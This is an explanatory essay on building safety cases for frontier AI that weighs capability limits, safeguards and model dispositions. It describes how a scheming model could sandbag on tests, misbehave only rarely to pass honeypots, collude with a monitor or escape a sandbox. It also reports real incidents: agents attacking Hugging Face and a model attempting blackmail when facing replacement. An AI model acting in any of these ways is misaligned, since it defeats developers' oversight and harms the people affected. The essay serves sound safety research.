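# Combining capability limits, safeguards and model dispositions in frontier AI safety cases

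## What a safety case is, and the three kinds of argument it can rest on

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Engineers have written them for decades in nuclear power, petrochemicals, rail and aviation. The practice grew out of a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that fixed design rules did not push manufacturers to assess the safety of the whole system. Reviewers treat a system as unsafe until its builder shows otherwise. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been working out how to write safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day).

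*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard general account, in which the developer writes the case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator then decides. The safety frameworks that many AI companies publish are company-wide policies, which typically list dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one triggers. A safety case instead concerns one system, and it has to justify the framework's thresholds as well as show that the company kept to them. The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI, uses a definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for a given application in a given environment.

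Safety cases have spread, but Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that they work. Most practitioners think they do, though some engineers argue that they create false assurance. AI companies are at an early stage of adopting them. In September 2026, OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the new processes the company had introduced.

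### Objective, scope, argument, evidence

Suppose a company called Larch has trained a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and the company must decide whether to sell access to it. Security teams want the model for defence, but criminals would want it too.

Larch first needs an objective, a statement of what "safe enough" means. It might aim for less than a 1-in-1,000 chance, over a year, that the model plays an essential part in a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion. Buhl and colleagues sketch a far stricter one, under which a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is unacceptable. No test of a model could demonstrate a figure like that directly, and they allow that early cases could make do with proxies such as capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a threshold of this kind. A model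 reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. (OpenAI was rewriting that document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it.)

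The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. Larch's case might cover paid access through its own servers, with filters and account monitoring, for one year. It would not cover publishing the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that would let anyone run the model without filters. The time limit matters because users keep finding better ways to prompt a model and better software to wrap around it. Buhl and colleagues' sketch therefore includes a buffer for a year of such improvements, and requires a new safety case once the improvements exceed it.

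The argument connects the evidence to the objective by breaking the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. A reviewer has to check the logic as well as the facts, since well-supported claims may still not imply the objective. The evidence can be almost anything observable, such as test scores, expert judgements, plans for handling incidents, or reports from a red team (people whose job is to attack the system before real attackers do). Evidence rarely proves a claim outright, so claims remain open to defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if true. Larch would face a defeater if it learned that its testers had run the model without the debugging tools that any competent attacker would use.

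### The three legs

Larch can defend its objective in more than one way. When several lines of argument support the same top claim, each with its own evidence, they are called legs.

The inability argument is that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm, even if it or its user tried. The evidence comes from capability tests. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps. A red team works out how someone could cause the harm and designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not cause it. The developer then trains the model further on those tasks and, if the model still fails, infers that it lacks the capability. For Larch, the tasks might be break-ins on replica corporate networks. The argument depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full capability, and on the absence of sandbagging, which is deliberate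 underperformance on a test. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later get out of a model. Even so, inability is the best established of the three arguments. AISI wrote in 2024 that capability tests sufficed for the models of the time, because those models could not pose certain severe risks such as irreversible loss of human control.

The safeguard argument is that measures around the model, such as filters, monitoring, sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and limits on access, would prevent the harm. The developer assumes that some users or models will try the best attack open to them, and has a red team look for it. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest models try to escape its training sandboxes and reach the live internet. A failed attack is good evidence for the safeguards only if the attackers were skilled. In *Towards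 evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) explicitly assume that the red team is better at subverting the safeguards than the model would be.

The propensity argument is that the model would not attempt the harm even if it could cause it. Developers support it with behavioural audits, including staged opportunities to misbehave, and with knowledge of training, for instance that the process lacked features which had produced bad behaviour in earlier models. The evidence for this argument is at present the weakest of the three. Clymer and colleagues point out that audits can miss rare inputs that trigger misbehaviour. A model that misbehaved once in a million runs would have a 99% chance of passing a 10,000-run audit, but would misbehave about a hundred times in a hundred million runs of ordinary use. A model could also pass by behaving well whenever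 it detected signs of a test. Balesni and colleagues judge the science too immature for a safety case to rest mainly on this argument, and give it a supporting role.

The names for the three arguments vary. *Safety Cases* calls the safeguard argument "control" and the propensity argument "trustworthiness", and adds a fourth category, deference to credible AI advisers. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) uses the same terms for the three arguments. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) treats inability, control and alignment as a hierarchy on which the literature agrees. "Alignment" can be ambiguous, because *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses "alignment safety cases" for the whole practice among frontier AI developers, including cases about chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's framework lists claims that a developer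 might make, but has no three-part scheme.

| Leg | Clymer and colleagues | Balesni and colleagues | OpenAI, malicious user | OpenAI, misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Inability | Scheming inability; harm inability | (settled earlier, by the capability threshold) | Lack of autonomous capability |
| Safeguard | Control | Harm control | Usage monitoring; trust-based access | System oversight; system architecture |
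| Propensity | Trustworthiness | Alignment via evaluation; alignment via training | Robustness (trained refusals) | Value alignment; instruction alignment |

The table's placement of OpenAI's robustness claim is debatable. OpenAI words the claim as an inability, saying that malicious users "cannot elicit the necessary capability". But the model still has the capability, and its trained refusals stop those users, so the claim is about disposition.

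### Two threats

The first of the two right-hand columns covers people misusing the model, and the second covers the model acting against its developer. Balesni and colleagues exclude misuse and consider only scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Clymer and colleagues cover both threats. Each kind of argument needs different evidence for each threat.

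An inability argument has to show different things for misuse and for a model acting alone. A criminal using Larch's model supplies the plan, the patience and the missing skills, so Larch must show that the model adds little to what the criminal could already do. A model acting alone has to run the whole operation and probably has to avoid being noticed. If Larch's model writes excellent attack code on request but loses track of any job that lasts more than an hour, the inability argument fails for misuse but may well hold for the model acting alone. The argument can also hold for misuse and fail for the model acting alone. Balesni and colleagues worry about a model that poisons its successor's training data or quietly sabotages safety research, and tests of how much it helps a hacker would be little evidence of whether it could do either.

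The safeguards also face different opponents. A malicious customer is outside the company, and Larch can close the account. A misaligned model may be working inside the company on its own code, perhaps on the monitoring software. Hacking skill matters to both threats. OpenAI warns in its framework that a highly capable model that can also operate autonomously for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitors, and so compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. After OpenAI's own agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

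The same evidence about a model's propensities can support opposite conclusions, depending on the threat. OpenAI's "instruction alignment" claim is that the model reliably follows instructions, and that those instructions rule out severe harm. This is reassuring when the concern is that the model might act on its own initiative. It is much less reassuring when a criminal is giving the instructions, because then the model needs to keep refusing through hours of deliberate pressure.

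### Chains and parallel legs

Claims can support a conclusion in two ways. In a chain, every claim must hold for the conclusion to be supported. Claims can also form parallel legs, each sufficient alone, so the conclusion loses its support only if every leg fails.

Larch's safety case needs both arrangements. It must show that criminals will not cause the harm with the model and also that the model will not cause it unprompted, which is a chain. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes this as common engineering practice: list the hazards first, then argue that the measures against each one suffice. Within a single threat the legs can run in parallel. Then, inside each leg, there is another chain. Clymer and colleagues' inability argument has six links:

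- the red team has identified ways to cause the harm;
- the proxy tasks really are prerequisites for them;
- the model fails the tasks even after further training;
- that training reliably brings out what the model can do;
- the model stays incapable for as long as it is in use;
- the red team is about as inventive as real users and the model would be.

If each link looks solid, with only a 2% chance of being false independently of the rest, the leg still has an 11% chance of containing at least one false link.

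Balesni and colleagues express the parallel arrangement as a product. The probability that a model causes an unacceptable outcome by scheming equals the probability that it can scheme, times the probability that it will scheme given that it can, times the probability that it causes the outcome given that it schemes. One tiny factor makes the product tiny, which is why a single argument could be enough to support the case. The formula does not assume independence, because the second and third factors are conditional, but those factors must therefore describe the dangerous case. Larch cannot estimate the second factor from the good behaviour of models in general, or of earlier and simpler ones. It needs the behaviour of a model capable of scheming, which might see through the audit. Balesni and colleagues add that any actual numbers would very likely be miscalibrated, so they offer the formula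 as a way to organise the reasoning.

Published arguments often mix chains and parallel legs. Balesni and colleagues present scheming inability and harm inability as separate routes to safety. But harm inability requires that the model was not sandbagging, and one way they suggest to establish this is to show that the model cannot reason its way to scheming. Scheming inability can therefore be both a parallel leg and a link in the harm inability argument. OpenAI's list of claims about misaligned models doesn't specify how the claims combine. *OpenAI rewrote its preparedness framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the claims are "not conjunctive" and that some unspecified subset would suffice. OpenAI's November account has the same ambiguity. The company describes its protections as layers, so that if one fails the others help, which suggests parallel legs. But it also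 explains that monitoring depends on how far a model's written reasoning and actions reveal unsafe behaviour, so that layer depends on a property of the model it is supposed to check.

### What independence is worth

If each of three parallel legs of a safety case has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now assume that half of each leg's 10% chance of failure comes from a common cause, meaning something that makes several legs fail together. One such cause could be evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If Larch's model can tell, it might sandbag on the capability tasks, hold back when the red team uses it to attack the sandbox, and behave well in the audit. If this happens with probability 5% and makes all three legs fail, each leg must fail for its own reasons in about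 5.3% of the remaining cases to keep its total at 10%. The probability that all three fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or just over 5%. That is about 50 times the 0.1% expected if the legs failed independently, although each leg is as reliable as before.

Errors private to one leg now add almost nothing to the total. A fourth leg, also 10% likely to be wrong, would cut the independent figure to 1 in 10,000, but if it is exposed to the same common cause, the total stays at 5%. Halving the chance of the common cause would halve the total. The 50% share is only an illustration. It can't be worked out from the legs' separate error rates, which are compatible with any joint failure rate from zero to 10%.

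Dependence has the opposite effect in a chain, where every claim must hold. If three claims each have a 10% chance of being false and their errors are independent, the chain fails 27% of the time. With the same half-shared errors, it fails 19% of the time, because the errors coincide more often. A reviewer who cannot tell which claims form a chain and which are parallel legs therefore does not know whether a common cause of error makes Larch's case weaker or stronger.

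## The view that each leg takes over as the last one fails

The simplest account is that each leg takes over when the last one fails. A weak model is safe because it can't do the harm, and a stronger one is safe because the safeguards would stop it. Once a model could beat any safeguards, it is safe only if it wouldn't try. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the arguments in this order as their systems became more powerful. Their fourth and last category, deference to AI advisers, is for systems too complex for people to judge. They compare the problem to protecting a diamond from a robber. The diamond might be safe because the robber is an infant, is in jail, or isn't the sort of person who steals, or the head of the security service might vouch for its safety.

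This order makes sense because each argument assumes more than the one before it. The inability argument needs no trust in the model, and it allows for the worst that users or the model could do in any realistic setting. The safeguard argument is just as pessimistic about users and models, but it assumes that the restrictions on them are in place. The propensity argument requires a belief about how the model will behave in situations that nobody has tested. A developer therefore has good reason to use the most conservative argument that still works while preparing the next one.

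The claims are also nested. If a model could not cause a catastrophe from an unmonitored server, it could not cause one from a monitored server either. The safeguard claim is therefore true whenever the inability claim is, and can remain true after the inability claim fails. Clymer and colleagues give an example based on a 2023 commitment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In their example, AI systems are probably safe if they cannot replicate on their own, or if their weights are secure and the company monitors their actions on its servers well enough. If the systems become able to replicate, the case can still rest on security and monitoring.

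The nesting doesn't give the safety case for a weak model two independent legs. The safeguard claim is true there only because the model is weak, and the evidence for both claims is the model's failure on the same capability tests. Those tests don't show whether the safeguards would hold against a capable model.

### Ratings of the individual arguments

Clymer and colleagues describe sixteen arguments that a safety case might use and rate them on three scales. Practicality is how close the argument is to being usable. Maximum strength is the most confidence it could give. A "strong" argument could reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level alone, a "moderate" one could do so together with others of similar strength, and a "weak" one can only supplement other arguments. Scalability is how capable a system the argument can cover. "Moderate" scalability means it still works for systems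 that automate at least half of cognitive work, by economic value, in one of the ten largest economies. "Strong" scalability means it works for systems whose output people cannot reliably check.

| Argument | Leg | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Inability | Moderate to strong | Strong | Weak |
| A second model monitors inputs and outputs | Safeguard | Strong | Strong | Weak to moderate |
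| The model must write out its reasoning, which a monitor reads | Safeguard | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| The model lacks the skills to fake good behaviour | Propensity | Strong | Strong | Weak to moderate |
| Patterns in how trained models generalise | Propensity | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Mathematical proof about behaviour | Propensity | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Truthful AI advisers | Deference | Moderate | Varies | Strong |

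The ratings broadly support the order. Capability tests score worst on scalability because a system that could do half of all cognitive work could probably also earn money and copy itself across the internet. Safeguards last longer, partly because a red team has advantages over the model. It knows the countermeasures, can refine its attacks over many attempts, and can use AI help. Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to fail when a model can devise escapes that the red team did not think of, or when its work is too difficult for people to check easily.

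But the ratings also show a problem with the later handovers. No argument gets full marks on all three scales, and the propensity arguments that are usable soon and apply to fairly capable systems reach only moderate strength, which by the paper's definition means they need other arguments beside them. The one propensity argument in the table that is both practical and strong is really an inability argument, because it rests on the model lacking the situational knowledge or planning skill to fake good behaviour. It applies to systems only somewhat more capable than those the capability tests cover. All the ratings are the authors' judgements from 2024, not measurements, and the practicality scores are the most likely to have changed since.

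### The first leg in detail

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give the best example of an inability argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which presents a template for cyberattacks. Their top claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They keep it qualitative because they think a number would suggest rigour that the field does not have.

The first step is to write risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI model does not raise this person to the next skill level, that of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer should test the AI model on at least the easiest risk models, since if it cannot help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. That inference is less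 safe for AI models than for people, who mostly learn easy skills first, because AI models sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard.

Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system and finds a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices score with only an internet search. However, volunteers in a study may not have a real attacker's motivation. A developer under commercial pressure also has a reason to choose tasks that its model does badly on.

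Finally, the developer runs the tests and argues that a low score reflects low ability. The score could mislead because the testers did not try hard enough or because the model was sandbagging. To address the first problem, Goemans and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of better prompts, tools and further training until the gains tail off. Even then, a state might train the model on a private database of software flaws that the testers lack. Goemans and colleagues thought sandbagging very unlikely in the models of 2024, and relied on further training to expose it. Sandbagging is now harder to dismiss, because *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of models that sandbagged.

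Goemans and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. They have no systematic way of dealing with defeaters. They treat each claim as true or false, though a developer would have varying degrees of confidence in them. They measure risk by whether the model raises an attacker's skill, which leaves out models that act alone and attackers who become no more skilled but can attack many more targets. The most serious gap is that nobody can be sure the list of risk models includes every important one. They call this "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases in frontier AI.

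The template also combines an inability argument with safeguards. Capability tests cover known kinds of attack, but developers cannot test for attacks that no one has thought of. For those, the developer must monitor how people use the model after release, revise the safety case if something new appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. These safeguards could fail. Harm might spread faster than the developer can respond, the developer would lose money by withdrawing the model, and it could not withdraw a model whose weights it had published. So even for a weak model, where the successor view expects one leg, the developer needs two. Each leg covers a different set of attacks, so neither can back up the other and both have to hold.

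### How the legs lean on each other

*Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which the AI Security Institute helped to write, warns that confidence in the inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. Close to the threshold, it matters much more whether the tests track real danger, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is sandbagging. This first leg therefore weakens gradually, and a developer has to decide when to stop relying on it without any single test result to mark the point.

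The institute also expects that safeguard arguments will usually need some claim about inability. For example, a developer arguing that its safeguards prevent misuse also has to argue that the model cannot cause the harm intentionally, because filters that stop criminals are little use if the model can get around them. The institute's plans for medium-capability models therefore include both safeguards and inability arguments.

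Clymer and colleagues' own safeguard argument has the same dependence. Its steps are almost identical to those of the inability argument, except that the proxy tasks test whether a user or model could evade the safeguards. If a second model does the monitoring, the developer must also show that this monitor is reliable, which requires a propensity argument. Deference similarly requires that the AI advisers be trustworthy.

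Safeguards sometimes support an inability argument instead of replacing it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* discusses an inability argument about scheming that assumes a model can't cause harm by scheming unless it understands its situation and can act stealthily. The argument doesn't prove that every route to harm requires those abilities. The complete safety case, an example called RobotCorp, addresses this gap by examining the routes one by one and adding safeguards.

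In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake and colleagues examine how a misaligned model inside an AI company could manipulate employees, perhaps by persuading an engineer to widen its access. They conclude that the first two legs, inability and safeguards, will both eventually fail against this threat because both depend on the model's capability staying below some threshold. The inability argument fails once the model can manipulate people well enough. The safeguard argument fails later, when the model becomes about as good as human experts, because the developer can no longer show that its red team attacks at least as well as the model would.

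This is compatible with the successor view if the second threshold is far above the first, because the developer then has a long period in which the safety case can rest on safeguards. If the two are close together, the safeguards may fail soon after they become necessary. Neither Clymer and colleagues nor Dassanayake and colleagues measure the distance between the thresholds, and it probably differs between threats. A model that is good at writing attack code might be poor at manipulating people, or the reverse.

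A developer can also become unable to support an inability argument before the model gains the capability. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example standard, 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each manipulation task. Meeting that standard would take about 4,600 attempts per task if every attempt failed, because 0.999^4600 is about 0.01. A single success would raise the number needed. Realistic tests of manipulation require human participants, so the cost alone might force a developer to rely on safeguards early. The results could also be misleading, because a model could manipulate the testers by hiding its skill.

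### How the risks combine across a whole system

Clymer and colleagues do more than put the legs in order. They also describe a complete safety case in six steps:

1. Describe everything the developer wants to deploy, including the models, the other software and the people involved, and the setting.
2. Replace "no catastrophe" with specific unacceptable outcomes, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers.
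3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the weights.
4. Divide the whole into small subsystems, such as one model and its monitor.
5. Estimate the risk that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome without help from others.
6. Estimate the risk from subsystems acting together.

The fifth step needs care because there may be millions of copies of a model. If 1,000 subsystems each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe would be 63%. Clymer and colleagues reject this calculation, mainly because developers would react to failed attempts. In their simplified case, the developer shuts everything down as soon as it catches one serious attempt. The risk is then the chance that any serious attempt occurs, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one.

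Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 49% chance of being caught, and the model can try again if neither happens. The chance of success before capture is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.49), or 2%. If there is a 10% chance that the model ever makes an attempt, the total risk is 0.2%. Clymer and colleagues warn that attempts are not really independent, because a model that fails without being caught may learn how the safeguards work. They suggest giving the model some failed practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

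The two factors can draw on different legs at the same time. The 10% could come from evidence about propensity and the 2% from evidence about safeguards. For each factor, Clymer and colleagues propose trying inability first and falling back on the other arguments if it fails, so each factor follows the successor order, but the calculation as a whole doesn't. They also want developers to consider different combinations of trustworthy and untrustworthy models, and to use propensity evidence to estimate how likely each combination is.

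The sixth step covers failures that the fifth misses. Shutting everything down after the first attempt does not help if thousands of copies attack at once. Copies might also threaten to disable hospitals or power grids that rely on them, or achieve together what none could achieve alone. For evidence about inability, a developer could measure whether research on a dangerous topic improves as the number of copies rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. For evidence about safeguards, it could monitor messages between copies. For evidence about propensity, it could look for anything that could make many copies misbehave together, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's training) that spreads from copy to copy.

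Company practice seems similarly mixed. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, a review by miclchen, reports that AI companies combine all three arguments and give more weight to safeguards and propensity as their models improve. The review cites an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR relied mainly on inability, since the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the figure was 12 hours, and Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk leaned heavily on safeguards. This is weak evidence, because the review is informal and miclchen wrote it with help from Claude Opus 4.6.

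### A model near the handover

Larch's model, which is good at finding software flaws, might be close to the point where its safety case has to rely on safeguards instead of inability. Suppose Larch follows the cyber template and finds that non-experts with an internet search score 10% on the exercises, apprentices score 40%, and non-experts using the model score 34%. The inability claim holds on these scores, but the tests are imprecise, and better prompts and software could add ten points within the year. Larch's reviewers estimate a 60% chance that the claim will stay true all year.

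Larch therefore adds filters and account monitoring. The safeguard leg depends on three claims: skilled attackers cannot get past the filters and monitoring (97% likely), the model cannot disable them from inside (96%), and the second model that does the monitoring reliably reports what it sees (97%). If the claims are independent, the leg has about a 90% chance of holding. The second claim is about the first model's inability, and the third is about the monitoring model's propensity.

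The case fails only if both legs fail. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%. If Larch's board accepts up to 5% (a very lax limit for a catastrophe), it can sell access to the model. But the figure would be 40% without the safeguards and 10% without the inability leg. Larch needs both legs to stay within the limit, so it has no redundancy.

As in Balesni and colleagues' formula, the 90% has to describe the dangerous case, which here is the one where the inability claim is false. Clymer and colleagues' rule for combining alternative arguments is conditional in the same way. If Larch's red team attacked the safeguards with help from today's model, which does not yet add much, it might conclude that they were 98% reliable, and Larch would estimate the total risk at 0.8% instead of 4%. A better test would use human experts, or a version of the model with extra training in attacks, to stand in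 for the model that Larch is worried about.

By the following year, the inability claim has only a 10% chance of holding for a more capable version. If the safeguards are still 90% reliable, the chance that both legs fail is about 9%. But the safeguard leg also depends on a claim about capability, that the model can't disable the monitoring. If that claim's probability drops from 96% to 80%, the safeguards' reliability falls to about 75%, and the chance that both legs fail rises to about 22%. The size of the drop is an assumption, but some drop is likely, since a model that is better at finding flaws in other people's software should be better at finding them in Larch's.

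Larch would then have to turn to propensity, and could offer audits and training records as evidence that the model is not disposed to cause harm. Dassanayake and colleagues consider such evidence insufficient for highly capable models at present. Some of it also suggests the opposite. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. Dassanayake and colleagues would let the audits add some support to the other two legs, but not replace them.

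## The view that several imperfect legs together are enough

A developer in Larch's position may have no single argument it can rely on. Some researchers and companies think several arguments can be enough together, because if one fails, another should still hold. If the model escapes its sandbox, a monitor should detect it, and if the monitor misses the escape, the model probably had no harmful purpose. Engineers call this defence in depth. OpenAI states it as a company principle in *How we think about safety and alignment*: "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy."

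On the successor view, a developer relies on one argument at a time and replaces it when it fails. With defence in depth, the developer maintains all the arguments at once, and none has to be strong enough alone. How much this helps depends on whether the other arguments still hold after one has failed, so anyone who relies on defence in depth should provide some evidence that they would.

### Three arguments against scheming

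Balesni and colleagues offer three core arguments for a safety case about scheming. One of them, scheming inability, is that the model cannot work out that scheming would serve its goals. To test this, a developer gives the model a goal and a strong incentive to scheme. The model has the ability if it realises that people with opposing goals oversee it, and then decides to play along, evade them or change their minds. Some models could scheme only by reasoning in their written output, where a reader would notice, while others could disguise that reasoning or do it without writing anything down.

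Harm inability is the claim that a scheming model could not cause a catastrophe even with no safeguards around it. To test this, Balesni and colleagues add relevant skills that the usual misuse tests leave out, such as sabotaging AI research or persuading a powerful person to do something extreme. They call the safeguard argument harm control, and regard it as an inability argument that counts the safeguards as part of the setting.

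One of these arguments can make up for a weakness in another. A model that cannot scheme might still do damage if an insider had secretly trained it to write flawed code. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a developer could close this gap in the scheming inability argument with tight security, or with evidence for either of the other two core arguments, namely that the model couldn't cause the harm even after such training or that the safeguards would catch it.

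But all three arguments assume that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability and that it isn't sandbagging, so a model that sandbagged successfully could undermine all of them at once. The main remedy Balesni and colleagues discuss is to train the model on examples of good performance on very similar tasks, which should make it hard for the model to feign incompetence. They are less sure this works for long tasks with many steps, because the model's situation may drift away from the training examples and the model may notice the difference.

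### Alignment evidence as support

The paper also covers two kinds of alignment evidence. One comes from honeypots, which are staged opportunities for the model to gain something by misbehaving, such as a chance to copy its own weights to an outside server. The other combines experiments on which features of training produce scheming with evidence that the model's own training lacked those features. Both have only a supporting role, because researchers don't agree on how to make a strong alignment argument or whether it's possible to make one.

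A scheming model could pass the honeypots even without recognising them as tests. It might think an opportunity was real and still judge it too risky. Or it might take good opportunities only rarely, say once in 10,000, and then it would have a 90% chance of passing 1,000 honeypots in a row. So evidence that the model can't recognise tests would not be enough to show that it wasn't scheming.

Nobody can estimate well how likely a model is to scheme if it can, which is the middle factor in Balesni and colleagues' formula, so the control argument assumes that the model is misaligned. It then estimates how often harm would follow if the model did scheme, which amounts to setting the first two factors to 1. The result is an upper limit. If safeguards hold the chance of harm to 0.75% for a model that is trying to cause it, the overall chance is at most 0.75%, however wrong the developer is about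 the model's motives.

In practice, the red team may prompt the model, or train it further, to carry out attacks the team has designed. Balesni and colleagues treat as untrusted any model that can scheme visibly, including one the developer uses as a monitor.

### An example with numbers

Balesni and colleagues apply all this to an invented case. An AI company wants an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to build training datasets for specialised models the company supplies to other companies. One such model might turn invoices into spreadsheets. The agent can do jobs that would take an engineer six to eight hours, which they predicted in 2024 that models would manage by early 2026. Judging by METR's 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6, they seem to have been about right. The agent can read the company's code and messages but has no unrestricted internet access. The danger is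 that it poisons a dataset so that the finished model sends a customer's payments to the wrong place.

Both inability arguments fail, so control is the only one of the three core arguments left. The agent does well on most tests of visible scheming and shows some ability to disguise it. When the developer tells it to carry out the poisoning in a simulation, it succeeds about half the time.

The developer tests control with a contest. A blue team proposes safeguards, a red team proposes a way to defeat them, and a judge decides whether the attack is fair and serious enough to try. This continues until the red team has no proposal that the judge accepts. In the first round, a weaker but trusted model checks the agent's work and passes the most suspicious items to people, but it misses subtle attacks. In the next round, the monitor is as capable as the agent, but the red team controls both and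 makes the monitor collude with the agent. The blue team keeps this monitor and adds probes, simple classifiers that check the agent's internal activity for signs of malicious action.

The combined monitoring misses 1% of attacks. Human reviewers examine the other 99% and fail to recognise 0.5% of them, so about 1.5% of attacks get through. Half of those fail because the agent makes mistakes, so about 0.75% succeed, which the judge accepts. The figures are illustrative, and Balesni and colleagues note that nobody had yet validated probes in the way the example requires.

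Adding a second safeguard does not always add a layer of defence. Here an attack gets through if either the automated monitoring or the human reviewer misses it, so adding reviewers raises the share of missed attacks from 1% to 1.5%. The developer still needs them to sort real attacks from false alarms. The monitor and the probes do back each other up, because the system combines their scores, and the developer trains them on different data to make shared mistakes less likely. The red team can make the monitor collude, so the test also covers the case in which the monitor has already failed.

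The test is more lenient about the probes. The red team may not train the agent against them, because Balesni and colleagues thought the blue team could never win if this were allowed, and the test would then reject good safeguards along with bad ones. The developer shows separately that the probes work across many languages and kinds of task, and that the agent can't learn to evade probes it has not seen. The claim about evasion is an inability claim, so a more capable agent might falsify it, and the 0.75% figure would then be too low.

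The developer also runs 1,000 honeypots, and the agent behaves safely in 99.9% of them. Probes find no sign that it is faking after the developer removes some wording that set off false alarms. The example ends with two figures, 0.75% for attacks that would succeed and 0.1% for misbehaviour in honeypots. Balesni and colleagues rightly don't multiply them. The product would be less than 1 in 100,000, but the 0.1% is the share of test scenarios that went badly, not the probability that the agent is misaligned. One bad result in 1,000 could be a slip, or it could be the only visible sign of an agent with hidden goals. Both figures also depend on probes and on nobody having stolen or retrained the model.

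They are less careful about adding up different threats. In their outline, they treat the overall risk as acceptable if the risk from each threat is acceptable. The paper lists seven example threats. If a deployment faced seven independent threats, each with a 0.75% chance of coming true, the chance of at least one coming true would be about 5%.

Balesni and colleagues' best answer to whether one argument survives the failure of another is their pessimistic assumption that the model wants to cause harm. The control figure already rests on that assumption, so a mistake about the model's motives cannot make the figure worse. The protection is much weaker if the control argument fails, perhaps because the model is a better attacker than the red team. They know of no reliable way to show that the red team is better. Only the alignment evidence would then be left, and they say that it cannot support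 a safety case on its own. Without safeguards the agent succeeded half the time, so the company's safety would depend mostly on whether the agent wanted to try.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI has turned defence in depth into working rules for its own models. In August 2026, after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes three safeguards that OpenAI expects to reinforce one another. Monitoring detects worrying behaviour, alignment makes it less likely, and security limits what the model can reach.

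OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only that kind of training, not later use of the model.

The documentation has to cover all three safeguards. For alignment, developers should find and repair training tasks that reward cheating. For containment, they should strengthen the sandboxes and the systems around them, and use partly trained versions of the model to attack both. For monitoring, they should watch for misbehaviour as it happens and have the run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

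OpenAI also wants people to check the safety case itself. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a second person looks for holes in the case, separately assesses the risk, and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If three reviewers each had an independent 70% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 97% of the time. Reviewers who read the same document are unlikely to be that independent, which is a good reason to also give them a dissent report.

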